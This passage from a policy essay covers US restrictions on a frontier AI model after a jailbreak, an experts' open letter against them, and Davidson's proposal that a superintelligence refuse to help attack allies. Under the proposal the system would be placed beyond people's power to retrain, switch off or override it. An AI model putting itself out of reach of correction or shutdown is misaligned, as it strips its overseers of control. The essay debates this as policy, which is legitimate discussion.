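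The June order lacked the openness his argument relies on, because allies had no debate to follow and no chance to lobby. Advance notice and a hearing would restore some of that openness without giving anyone a veto.

Two days after the order took effect, more than a hundred cybersecurity specialists, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued against it in an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to SC Media, they wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said the jailbreak had only produced a security review of code, which other American models and the Chinese Kimi could also do. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that they also warned the order could help American adversaries more than it hurt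 them.

The German Marshall Fund, apparently describing the same letter, says the signatories included senior experts from allied countries. It also reports that leading voices called the order an own goal that weakened the allies' common cyber defence. These experts had a professional interest in getting the tools back, but others can test their main claim, and Anthropic's comparison with eight other models supports it. Lutnick lifted the controls sixteen days later but did not credit the letter. The signatories had asked him to restore access, not to give allies a part in the next decision. The Fund suggests a transatlantic working group for that purpose.

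### AI built to refuse attacks on partners

Davidson looks for a restraint that would hold even if the United States became overwhelmingly strong. In his scenario, it produces 99 per cent of the world's output and partners have little left to withhold. He argues that before then, partners should insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. If China built the superintelligence, it would likewise refuse to help China do so. In one version of the proposal, the system would also ensure that partners kept equal access to frontier AI.

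The United States might not have to give up much. It could still defend itself and grow as rich as it liked, and it has little wish to conquer Britain or Japan. In exchange, other countries would cooperate with it and would have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. This is the bargain Ikenberry describes, except that an AI system, rather than institutions, would restrain the leading state.

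But a refusal that Americans could remove would not reassure anyone. They might retrain the system, switch it off, send the army to destroy its data centres, or build a more powerful system without the restriction. To rule this out, the United States would have to give AI permanent control over much of its military and political power. Davidson acknowledges that Americans might find this insane. Their government has already objected to much milder limits, in its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

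The same problem makes the promise hard to verify. Inspectors could perhaps check how a developer trained the system and test whether it refused to plan an attack on Japan. But they would also need to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the system later, and inspecting a training run can't settle that. Davidson compares it to predicting who would win a civil war.

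Davidson thinks a gradual path is more realistic. The United States would give more and more responsibility to systems that refuse such orders, and there would be no single moment at which people lost the power to take it back. Partners could begin by asking to see the rules that developers write for models the American government uses, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. Davidson wants partners to start now, because each advance in American AI would leave them with less to bargain with.
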